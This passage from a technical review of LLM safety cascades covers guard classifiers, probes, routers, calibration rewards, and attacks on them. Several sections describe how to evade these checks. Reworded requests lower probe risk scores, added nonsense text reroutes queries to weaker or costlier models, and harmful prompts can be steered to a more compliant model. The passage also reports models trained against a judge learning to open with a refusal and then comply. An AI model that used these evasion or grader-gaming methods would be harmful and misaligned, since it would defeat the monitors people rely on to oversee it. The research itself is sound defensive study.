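On the familiar test, the full cascade did worse than either classifier alone. Putting the pattern filter in front of LightGBM had already lowered F1 to 0.909, so the filter caused the loss. The filter classified 18% of the prompts by itself, and later stages could not correct its mistakes. Adding Mamba raised F1 by only 0.002.

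This gain is small even though the classifiers mostly fail on different prompts. On the familiar test, only 23% of errors overlapped between Mamba and a support vector machine, another classifier that uses word frequencies. A cascade depends on this low overlap, but it helps only with the errors that the first stage escalates.

On the unfamiliar test, the filter and LightGBM together passed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks as harmless. Escalation caught 397 of these, but the other 1,910, or 60% of all the attacks, got through, mostly because LightGBM had scored them too low to escalate. Mamba alone missed about 2.5% of the attacks. The cascade cost an estimated $3.58 per million requests to run, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone.

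However, Mamba's own result looks better than it is. Attacks made up 97% of the unfamiliar test, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. Judging from its accuracy and recall, Mamba flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. All three tests used the same trained version of Mamba, so it may also have been trained on some of the sources that were new to LightGBM. Such exposure made a large difference for Gemma-2B, a larger model, which scored 0.997 on the unfamiliar test after training on all nine sources and 0.795 after training on four.

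Widening the margin around the boundary from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the cascade's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 on unfamiliar attacks, but by only 0.001 on the familiar test. A developer who tuned the margin on familiar data would therefore see no reason to accept the extra escalations.

### Cascades that start with a probe

A probe can make the first stage cheaper still. The monitor in *Beyond Linear Probes*, as described earlier, adds terms to a linear probe only while the score is uncertain. With z for the answering model's activations, averaged over the prompt, the score after n steps is

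s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k running from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64

The linear part treats each activation separately. The k = 2 term adds interactions between pairs of activations, the k = 3 term adds interactions among triples, and the largest version goes up to k = 5. The researchers trained the linear part first, froze it, and then trained each new term on top of the earlier ones. When they trained all the terms together instead, the classifier was unreliable if it stopped early.

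The experiments tested the monitor on WildGuardMix with activations from four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. Using all five terms raised F1 over the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100. The gains were larger for some types of harm, with accuracy rising by almost 10 points on requests for private information about individuals. The cascade often matched the full classifier while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

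Routing does save compute, but there was little accuracy to gain. Later steps can draw a finer boundary, but they have no new information about the request because every step uses the same averaged activations.

McKenzie and colleagues instead passed uncertain cases from a probe to a separate language model. They trained the probe on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and attempts to elicit harmful answers. They ranked the conversations by probe score and sent a chosen percentage nearest the median to the language model. For those conversations, they averaged the two monitors' scores.

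Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending it all of them. In general, combining the probe with a language model matched the language model alone at a half to a third of the cost. Adding even a 1-billion-parameter monitor that did worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two make different errors. No combination beat the best monitor, Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully written prompt. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, not far above the best probe's 43%.

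The rule for choosing which conversations to escalate depends heavily on the test data. McKenzie and colleagues escalated a window of conversations centered on the median probe score rather than on 0.5, because the probe's scores were imperfectly calibrated. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the rule would send ordinary conversations to the language model and leave the highest-scoring ones to the probe alone. A developer would then have to move the window toward the highest scores.

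### How scores change on new data

A threshold chosen on one dataset works on another only if a given score means the same thing on both. *Beyond Linear Probes* found its classifiers reasonably well calibrated at every step, but it measured this within a single dataset, WildGuardMix. Even there, F1 for the largest Gemma model tested was about 98 on examples held out from the training portion but about 89 on the official test portion.

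The researchers also applied the classifier to other datasets, keeping the threshold at 0.5. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, it caught 82% of the toxic prompts, but only 44% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it flagged 32% of the harmless texts. *Beyond Linear Probes* attributes these results mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, the classifier flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat labels harmless. A developer who uses such a classifier is therefore applying its training data's definition of harm, which may differ from the company's own policy.

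Labels can also be wrong by any definition. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI on its own guard models, gives a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for its smaller model across seven benchmarks. After reviewing the failures, the company concluded that most of the apparent misses were labeling errors in the benchmarks. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, these benchmarks can't distinguish a guard that misses 1% of harmful requests from one that misses 4%.

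Unfamiliar attacks cause a more dangerous change because they can lower the scores of harmful prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested a support vector machine with isotonic calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies. The classifier caught 95.5% of familiar attacks but only 27% of attacks from new sources. It gave almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so attacks in new vocabulary looked harmless, a problem that calibrating on familiar prompts could not reveal.

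It is hard to predict whether obfuscated prompts will make a classifier miss more attacks or flag more harmless prompts. Obfuscating the familiar prompts reduced the share of attacks Gemma-2B caught from 97% to 56%. DeBERTa, another neural classifier, still caught 86%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 97% to 57%. As a first stage, Gemma-2B would have let many attacks through, while DeBERTa would have sent many harmless prompts to the second stage. LightGBM, which needs much less compute, did better than both on this test.

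McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labeled conversations from the setting where the probe would run made it noticeably better at ranking conversations by stakes. With more such examples, it outperformed the best prompted language model. This approach works for a new medical application, where a developer can collect examples in advance, but less well for a new kind of attack, which someone first has to notice.

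### Routing when the type of harm is new

*False Floors* examined how routers behave when whole categories of harmful request are missing from their training data. Its routers choose which model answers a request, so the results apply only indirectly to routing between guard models. The main data come from HELM Safety, a public evaluation in which 44 models responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two automated judges scored the responses, and the study counted a response as harmful if either judge did.

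The router predicts from a request's text how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, and can then send the request to the model with the lowest predicted risk. In one version of the test, the researchers split the requests at random, so each category appeared in both training and test data. In the other, they held out entire categories for testing.

A router is worthwhile only if it beats using one model for every request, and the result depends on how the researcher picks that model. The fair baseline is the model with the lowest harm rate on the training requests, because nobody could identify the best model on the test requests before seeing the test labels. Choosing with the test labels instead lowered the baseline's harm rate by only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits, depending on how many models were available, but by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the researchers held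 out categories.

The table shows harm rates on held-out categories from a closely related run, in which the advantage for two models was slightly smaller.

| Models available | One model, chosen with test labels | One model, chosen with training labels | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With all 44 models available, at least one always had a perfect record on the held-out requests. If that model is picked as the baseline after the results are known, no router can beat it, even one that predicts every outcome correctly. Against the fair baseline, which doesn't use the held-out results, the router lowered the harm rate by an average of 0.7 to 3.1 points, though its median advantage was zero.

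Little of this gain came from matching requests to models. The researchers let the router blend its prediction for each request with each model's average predicted risk, and tuned the blend on the training data. The tuning usually put all the weight on the averages, so the router sent every request to a single model. In 82% to 91% of the groups of models tested, the fair baseline used that same model. Nearly all of the average gain came from the other groups, where the router chose a better single model.

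Under random splits, where the test categories were familiar, the router did beat even the baseline chosen with the test labels, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Given one harmful and one harmless outcome, it ranked the harmful one as riskier 86% of the time under random splits and 65% of the time on held-out categories. It did worst on the requests that most models answered harmfully, where mistakes matter most. On those requests, switching away from the fair baseline raised the harm rate by 33 points.

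The baseline effect varies a lot between datasets. *False Floors* checked seven safety datasets, and the effect for pairs of models was below one point on all except the main one. Three of the seven met a statistical test that the researchers had specified in advance. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, the advantage rose from 0.3–0.4 points under random splits to about 2.7 points when the researchers held out whole groups of tasks. The effect also depends on the choice of judge. With 44 models, it shrinks from 11.3 points to 1.2 if only one of the two judges counts.

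These results don't show that a router between guard models would fail in the same way. *SafeRoute* trained its router on WildGuardMix alone, and the router beat the entropy rules on ToxicChat and two other outside datasets, though it lost to plain entropy on OpenAI's moderation data. *SafeRoute* did not hold out whole categories of harm from training, and it published no results for individual requests that would let others redo the comparison.

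*False Floors* tested 96 cascades on AgentDojo, including those mentioned earlier. It compared each cascade with the best fixed mixture of models that would cost the same, using training data to choose both the cascade and the mixture. Sixteen cascades had lower harm rates than the mixtures they were compared with, by at most 0.47 points, and six of those sixteen cost more in practice than planned. Thirteen of the sixteen also completed at least 70% of the users' tasks. Only one of those thirteen owed its low harm rate to escalation, while the other twelve benefited from the choice of a cheap model that was already safe.

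### From benchmark scores to live traffic

Benchmarks are useful for comparing costs because every system processes the same requests, often on the same hardware. They can also show which of two escalation rules works better on a given dataset. However, absolute scores quickly become outdated. In the comparison in *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware AI's 0.8-billion-parameter guard outscored open guards of up to 27 billion parameters, so a developer today might replace a small and a large guard with one newer small guard.

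Benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance when harmful requests are rare. On the familiar test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, 98% of the prompts that LightGBM flagged were attacks. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, as in the earlier worked example, that share would fall to about 3.5%. F1 doesn't reflect this drop because it depends on how many harmful examples the researchers put in the test.

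The test sets are also too small to measure the error rates a deployed system needs. The familiar test contained about 2,700 harmless prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean only about three false alarms.

Researchers often remove the hardest cases as well. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as having middling stakes or could not rate confidently. This gave them cleaner labels, but a live system has to handle those conversations too. They are also the ones most likely to need a second check, so the escalation rates in such experiments are a poor guide to how much the second stage would have to process in practice.

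None of these experiments tested a cascade against an attacker who could keep trying and build on the changes that worked. The changes to the obfuscated prompts in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* were random. McKenzie and colleagues came closer with about 100 prompts written by hand to mislead their probe. Removing the word "emergency" from a harmless question about emergency exit doors changed its label from high-stakes to low-stakes. Jokes and ethical language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering", sometimes lowered the scores of dangerous requests. So did putting a request for instructions on harassing people in the street after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

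## Training experiments: teaching a model to state risk accurately

In these benchmark experiments, researchers added probes and routers to a finished model as separate components. A developer can instead train the answering model itself to signal that a request needs a second check. The signal is only as useful as the labels used in training, which may mark refusals, wrong answers or harm.

### Markers for refusal, confidence and harm

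In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put a special marker at the start of every training response, one kind for refusals and another for normal answers. The trained model writes a marker first, so the probability it gives to the refusal marker works as a score. A developer can set a threshold on that score, and could escalate requests that exceed it instead of refusing them.

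The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals, and about 1,000 harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. On a test with 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer, the marker raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 and cut wrongful refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%. The refusal rate on unsafe requests rose only from 99.2% to 99.5%, so very little of the gain concerned safety. The test also covers requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer or ask about the model's feelings. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the refusal rate on unsafe requests to 100%, but wrongful refusals rose to 22.8%.

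The marker's probability estimates how likely the model is to refuse, not how likely the request is to be harmful. The estimate was rough even for refusals. The expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.27 for the model's actual responses, or 0.23 after the researchers softened the probabilities.

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-REF, a method that places the marker after the answer. The model answers each training question, and the researchers mark correct answers "confident" and wrong ones "unconfident". Training on the wrong answers would teach the model to repeat them, so for those examples they trained it only on the marker. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" marker divided by the combined probability of both markers.

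Llama 3 8B then sent the questions it was least confident about to Llama 3 70B. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, sending 39% of questions matched the accuracy of using the larger model for everything. The best alternative, which used the probability a fine-tuned model gave to its own answer, needed to send 90%. Yet its probabilities were more accurate by one standard measure, the Brier score, so, as with *SafeRoute*, better probabilities did not guarantee better routing. When the researchers trained Self-REF on a different set of questions, it needed to send 70% of MMLU questions instead of 39%.

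Self-REF would not help with the fraudulent bank message described earlier, because the model would be confident in its answer, and the answer would be correct. *SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead trained models to judge whether their answers are harmful. The model ends each answer with a tag, "harmful" or "harmless", and a simple filter replaces any answer tagged "harmful", though it could just as easily escalate the answer.

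The researchers first took examples from toxicity datasets, had a language model explain why each was harmful or harmless, and trained the target model on the explanations and labels. They then trained it to tag its own answers as harmful or harmless, using ordinary questions and answers as harmless examples and text generated by GPT-3.5 as harmful ones. On nine well-known jailbreaks, the success rate of attacks against Vicuna, an open model, fell from 61.1% to 5.2%. On jailbreaks collected from the internet, the success rate fell only from 56.1% to 38.2%.

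The second test included topics that OpenAI's policy restricted but that toxicity data rarely covers. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 6% for malware but rose from 52% to 87% for financial advice. After the researchers added training data for each restricted topic, the overall rate dropped to 8.6%. The model had learned to tag only the kinds of harm labeled in its training data, so a developer who wants it to escalate a new kind has to supply examples.

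### Switches inside a model

Other researchers have trained a switch that changes how the model itself responds. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, called theirs SafeSwitch. It uses two probes and multiplies their outputs:

P(harmful answer) = P(request is harmful) × P(model complies)

If the result is above 0.5, the system turns on a small set of extra weights that steer the model toward a refusal with an explanation. A request that is 90% likely to be harmful but only 10% likely to get an answer scores 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), so the extra weights stay off. For escalation, it would make sense to keep both the product and the probability of harm. The product shows whether the answer needs checking, while the probability of harm could help a reviewer notice a user who keeps trying to get harmful answers.

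Using two probes raised F1 by at least 4 points over a single probe that predicted harmful answers directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the switch cut the share of unsafe requests that the model complied with from 58.1% to 6.6%. Its score on harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 73.5 to 62.5. Keeping the extra weights always on cut compliance further, to 2.3%, but also cut the score on harmless requests to 36.5. These results are probably optimistic, because the training refusals answered instructions from the same two benchmarks used for testing. When the training refusals came only from the benchmark not being tested, compliance was 29.6%.

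Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, trained a router inside the model on harm labels. They found the layers whose activations best separated harmful from harmless requests and added "safety experts", copies of part of each layer, alongside the original. They trained the experts on 1,000 harmful requests, froze them, and then trained the router on the same requests plus 915 harmless ones. For each example, this part of the router's loss was

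−log(weight on the safety experts) if the request was harmful

−log(weight on the original part) if it was harmless

On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the share of acceptable responses from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65.2% to 90.8%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on harmless requests that look dangerous barely changed. For Qwen2.5 7B, acceptable responses rose from 40.4% to 72.4%, but its score on those harmless requests fell from 96.4 to 82.0. The standard for "acceptable" was loose because GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

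SafeSwitch and UpSafe both work within a single model, so nothing outside that model checks a request that the switch misclassifies. They also make one decision per request, but a developer needs an accurate probability to set escalation thresholds.

### Rewards that favor the true probability

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. For a stated risk q, the Brier score is (q − 1)² if the request turns out to be harmful and q² if it is harmless, and lower is better. If the true risk is p, the expected score is

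p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated risk. The second is zero only when q = p, so overstating or understating the risk makes the expected score worse.

A reward for a correct verdict does not have this property. Suppose the model answers "harmful" with probability q and earns 1 if it is right. Its expected reward, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), is linear in q. If p is below one half, the reward is highest at q = 0, so training pushes q toward zero whether the risk is 30% or 0.1%. *SanSi* (2026) likewise points out that when a model chooses among several options, this reward trains the answer and not the probability.

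Another common proper rule is the log score, which is −log(q) for a harmful request and −log(1 − q) for a harmless one. The table compares the rules for a request whose true risk is 0.001. The verdict is "harmless" whenever the stated risk is below 0.5. Each extra loss is the increase over the loss from stating the true risk.

| Stated risk | Chance that the verdict is right | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
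|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

If the model outputs 0.0001, the extra Brier loss is less than one millionth. This increases its total expected loss by less than 0.1%, which would be hard to notice in training. The same output increases the log score by about 18%.

But this error matters a lot for escalation. With the costs used earlier, the threshold for a second check was 1 in 7,500, or about 0.00013. A request with a true risk of 0.001 should therefore get a check. If the model understated that risk as 0.0001, it would answer right away, at an expected cost of 10 instead of 2.2 with a check. Overstating it as 0.01 would change nothing, because the request would still get a check. Yet the Brier score penalizes that overstatement 100 times as much as the understatement,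 and the log score about five times as much. Both rules are best at the true probability, but when a model can't reach it, they favor understating the risk, which is the less safe error.

The log score has no upper limit, so a single example labeled harmful can dominate training if the model gave it almost no risk, even if the label was wrong.

### Calibration rewards in practice

Most research on training with proper scoring rules concerns factual accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and state its confidence q. The reward combined correctness with the Brier score:

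reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

This doesn't work with every proper rule. With the log score, an answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero does better, earning 0. Damani and colleagues proved that the combination works for bounded scoring rules if correctness has enough weight.

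Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model had a calibration error of 0.37. The new reward reduced this to 0.03 with about the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.46 with the correctness-only reward and 0.21 with the new one. The new reward therefore still helped on unfamiliar questions, but a typical gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy is far too large for a threshold of 1 in 7,500.

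Newer work applies similar rewards to decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The model samples an option from its own probabilities, and its reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. At 90% confidence, a correct choice gets a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one gets -0.9. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that, on average, this changes the model in the same direction as minimizing the Brier score. In three training runs, *SanSi* had calibration errors of 0.064 to 0.093 with this method, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 with ordinary supervised training, at similar accuracy.

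*Narrow Decision Models* recommends training directly on the scoring rule when the right label is known, because sampling options adds noise. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the only feedback is the result of the action the system took. Escalation often provides only this kind of feedback, because reviewers find out whether an escalated request was harmful, but nobody examines the requests that the first stage let through.

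The company TypeSafe trains a commercial decision model, Jev, on proper scoring rules, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the full method is unpublished. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to compare the quality of answers, accepting its confident verdicts and escalating the rest to a reasoning model. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this approach was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. It worked less well on pairs designed to mislead judges through writing style.

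A single probability can also hide a lack of information. In an example from *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026), a wrong decision has a loss of 100 and deferring has a loss of 45. When the only options are "true" and "false", the model assigns about 63% to "true", so acting on "true" has an expected loss of about 37 and looks better than deferring. When "undetermined" is added as an option, the model assigns 40% to "true", 23% to "false" and 37% to "undetermined". The probability that "true" is correct could then be anywhere from 40% to 77%. In the worst case, the expected loss is 60 for acting on "true" and 77 for acting on "false", so deferring is safer. The request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" is similar because its risk depends on facts that are not in the text.

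### Separating the report from the answer

A model that reports on its own answer can improve its calibration score by changing the answer. Even a model that reports the true probability p of an outcome has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain. Damani and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for calibration may deliberately give wrong answers and report zero confidence in them. Similarly, a model rewarded only for stating risk accurately could write a clearly harmful answer, report a risk of 100% and get a perfect score.

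One way to prevent this is to reward the report separately, so that its score doesn't affect the training of the answer. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 with reports they called "confessions", which they rewarded only for honesty. The model can then use the report to admit a fault without lowering the reward for its answer.

Damani and colleagues tested a stricter separation by training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, slightly worse than the 0.03 and 0.21 of the model trained to do both tasks. Separation also requires running two large models. These results again concern factual questions, where only the reward could encourage a model to hide its mistakes.

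### Correcting scores for rare harm

Researchers usually train on data with far more harmful requests than real traffic contains. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless ones. Even a perfectly calibrated score then has to be converted before use:

odds in use = odds on training data × (odds of harm in use ÷ odds of harm in training data)

In the earlier example, this correction turned a score of 0.9 on data where half the requests were harmful into a risk of about 0.9% in traffic where one request in 1,000 was harmful. If harmful requests are ten times rarer than the developer thinks, the correct risk is 0.09%.

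A developer can also convert the thresholds instead of the scores. The earlier thresholds of 1 in 7,500 for escalating a request and about 1.8% for blocking it correspond to scores of about 0.12 and 0.95 on the balanced data. A first stage that escalated only scores near 0.5 would therefore use much too narrow a band.

Balanced training data also makes the Brier score more sensitive to differences between small risks of harm. Real-world risks of 0.001 and 0.0001 become 0.5 and 0.09 on the balanced scale, so mistaking one for the other adds 0.17 to the expected Brier loss instead of less than one millionth. A developer can therefore train on balanced data and convert the scores back to real-world risks afterwards.

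The correction assumes that training data and real traffic differ only in the proportion of harmful requests. This is false if the harmless training examples were chosen because they look suspicious, like the borderline requests that Jain and colleagues added. Suspicious wording is then much more common among harmless requests in training than in real traffic, so the model learns to treat it as weak evidence of harm, and the corrected score will be too low.

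### Where the labels come from

Calibration research uses factual questions partly because they have answer keys. Harm labels usually come from people or other models applying a policy, and most training on them rewards only the model's verdict. *RSafe* (2025) trained a guard model to reason about a request before labeling it, giving full reward for the right label and none for the wrong one. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) also used an all-or-nothing reward, with a language model comparing the guard's output to the correct label. When the harmless examples resembled those from an earlier stage of training, the guard got nearly perfect rewards but did worse on harmless requests in testing.

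Little published work seems to train models directly to escalate based on harm. SafeRoute comes close, but its labels show whether a larger guard would correct a smaller one, not how much harm a mistake would cause. SafeSwitch and UpSafe use harm labels to change the model's own behavior. None of the three accounts in training for the resources a second check uses, and none was tested on traffic in which harm was rare.

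Human labels can be unreliable. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) had two people label 200 model responses under the same guidelines. The two labelers' agreement had a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers selected the responses using the verdicts of two automated judges, so people might agree more often about ordinary traffic.

When harmful requests are rare, even small labeling errors matter. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch all of them, but also mislabel one harmless request in 1,000. About half the requests labeled harmful are then harmless. A model trained on those labels would learn to escalate the kinds of harmless requests that confuse reviewers. If reviewers see only escalated requests, the labels will also leave out the harmful requests that the first stage missed, so retraining can't correct those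 misses. The developer also has to label a random sample of the requests that weren't escalated.

### How penalties shift the threshold

Instead of training a probability, a developer can reward the decision itself. Suppose that failing to escalate a harmful request has a penalty of M, and escalating a harmless one has a penalty of 1. The model does best by escalating when pM > 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (M + 1)

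If misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, the model should escalate only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. Penalizing a miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm teaches the model to let through anything with a risk below about 1%. A threshold of 1 in 7,500 requires penalizing a miss 7,499 times as heavily.

Such a large penalty creates the opposite problem early in training. As with the penalties used earlier, a model that can't yet distinguish between requests does best by escalating everything. It may then take a long time to learn which requests are safe to let through. Training on a proper scoring rule avoids building these penalties into the model and lets the developer change the threshold later without retraining.

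### Learning to please the grader

A model trained against an automated judge may learn to avoid being flagged instead of avoiding harm. Lee and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer requests, with Jev scoring how harmful each answer was. The experiment trained the models' answers, not their decisions to escalate, but it shows what happens when a model has many chances to adapt to a first stage.

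In a system that escalates based on confidence, the judge passes a response without a second check if it is at least 93% sure the response is harmless. Before training, Jev wrongly passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) this way, but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Requiring 99% confidence cut the misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but meant escalating 63% of all responses.

The researchers then compared two rewards based on the same judge, Jev. One was 1 minus Jev's estimated probability of harm. The other was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They used a separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, to count harmful answers that Jev had passed with high confidence.

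The share of such answers fell in all 11 runs that used the probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven of them. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. The share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs that used the all-or-nothing reward, both on Llama. That reward still made the model look safer on HarmBench, a standard test, where the attack success rate fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the increase in such answers.

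The type of reward may not be the only cause. When the researchers used the probability from another guard model, WildGuard, the results depended on which model was used to judge harm. Confidently passed harm did not change when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss it rose in both runs and more than doubled in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the requested content anyway.

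The automated counts were also too high. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged. Stronger judges missed nearly all of the ten responses in the sample that Jev had confidently passed and people labeled harmful. GPT-4o mini, which handled escalated cases in the experiment, caught none of the ten when given them directly, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one. The two human labelers had disagreed on all ten.

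## Attack experiments: manipulating judgments of difficulty and risk

McKenzie and colleagues lowered their probe's scores by manually rewording requests. Attackers can search for such changes systematically. Those who want a harmful answer try to make a dangerous request look safe. Others, who want a better model at a lower price or want to run up a company's bills, make easy requests look hard. A saboteur can make harmless requests look dangerous, which floods the second stage with false alarms.

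Most published experiments tested attacks on cost-saving routers, image classifiers, or guard models that block requests instead of escalating them, so they are indirect evidence about safety cascades. Evidence about deployed safeguards comes mainly from developers' own red-teaming and from incidents such as the June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

### Making easy requests look hard

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked four open-source routers that choose between a weak model and a strong, more expensive one. Each router scores a question's difficulty and uses the strong model if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds so that about half of ordinary questions went to the strong model, then added the same short piece of nonsense text to every question.

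When the attacker had full access to the router, the added text sent the strong model an average of 94% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak model. Text prepared on a different router, without querying the target, still redirected 70% on average, though only 16% for one pair of routers. The strong model usually answered normally despite the added text. On grade-school math, where the strong model was much better than the weak one, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

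The researchers also tried the text on commercial routers in late 2024. On Unify, it moved between 79% and 91% of the weak model's questions to the strong model and raised the cost by a factor of about 1.7. On NotDiamond, which already sent 82% of questions to the strong model, it moved between 15% and 21% of the rest. On OpenRouter, some versions of the text had no effect, while others made the router send every question to a model that cost over eight times as much.

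For one router, a filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the altered questions, with a 3% false alarm rate. When the researchers altered the questions with text that read more naturally, the filter caught none of them at the same setting. The more natural text still changed where the routers sent 51% to 100% of questions, depending on the router and the test.

A safety classifier may have the same weakness, because here a score changed greatly while the question and the quality of the answer did not. Shafran and colleagues suggested that rerouting could help attackers evade moderation, but left this to future work. In a safety cascade, raising a request's score only triggers a second check, so the attacker has to lower it. When the researchers tried to lower difficulty scores with full access, they moved 1% to 80% of the strong model's questions to the weak model. On the router built from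 a language model, the added text raised scores more often than it lowered them. One likely reason is that nonsense makes a question look more complex. That reason applies only to difficulty, so the result doesn't suggest that risk scores are hard to lower.

Raising the score would be dangerous if a company relied on its router to keep some requests away from its most capable model, because an attacker could get more help by making a request look hard.

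### Making dangerous requests look safe

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four routers against three threats. In "cost escalation", an attacker intercepts other people's simple questions and sends them to an expensive model. In "quality hijacking", the attacker sends other people's hard questions to a weak model. In a "safety bypass", the attacker is the user, and sends a harmful request to a model that is more likely to comply.

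The safety bypass test used 250 harmful prompts, made by asking each of 50 questions directly and with each of four jailbreak methods. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, and the weak model, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. The table shows how often the routed system gave a harmful answer.

| Router | No attack on the router | Attacker without access to the router | Attacker who sees the router's scores |
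|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 42.8% | 63.7% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past questions | 45.2% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 47.3% | 52.4% |
| Language model | 40.4% | 50.8% | 39.5% |

The results in the middle column may overstate what an outsider could do, because the researchers used these same four routers to select the examples they based the attack on. Attacks on the matrix factorization router did the most damage. An attacker who could see its scores diverted to Mixtral 92% of the prompts that would have gone to GPT-4o, which brought the rate of harmful answers close to Mixtral's 76%.

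Rerouting alone cannot raise the rate much further, because the requests still have to get past the least safe model. If the fallback model is more cautious than the main one, the attacker aims to avoid being rerouted. *False Floors* considered what would happen if an attacker could keep every request on a cascade's cheap model, but did not run an attack that achieved this. Such control would make no difference where the cheap model was already safe, but it would remove the whole benefit of the one cascade, described earlier, that depended on escalation.

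As a defense, Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector, also called RerouteGuard. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest that someone has altered it. The check takes about 9 milliseconds. On four sets of questions, the detector was 99% to 100% accurate, while a version of Llama Guard did no better than guessing.

These tests provide limited evidence about safety. The detector was trained and tested on the same three attack methods, although the tests used new attack texts. The attacks were designed to send questions to the strong model, and the tests did not include the 250 harmful prompts. The paper gives the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Even at 2.5%, if one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about 4% of blocked requests would be attacks.

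The researchers also let attackers adapt to the detector. Attackers who could see only its scores never succeeded, but those with full access succeeded 26% to 32% of the time.

### Hiding an attack from the model itself

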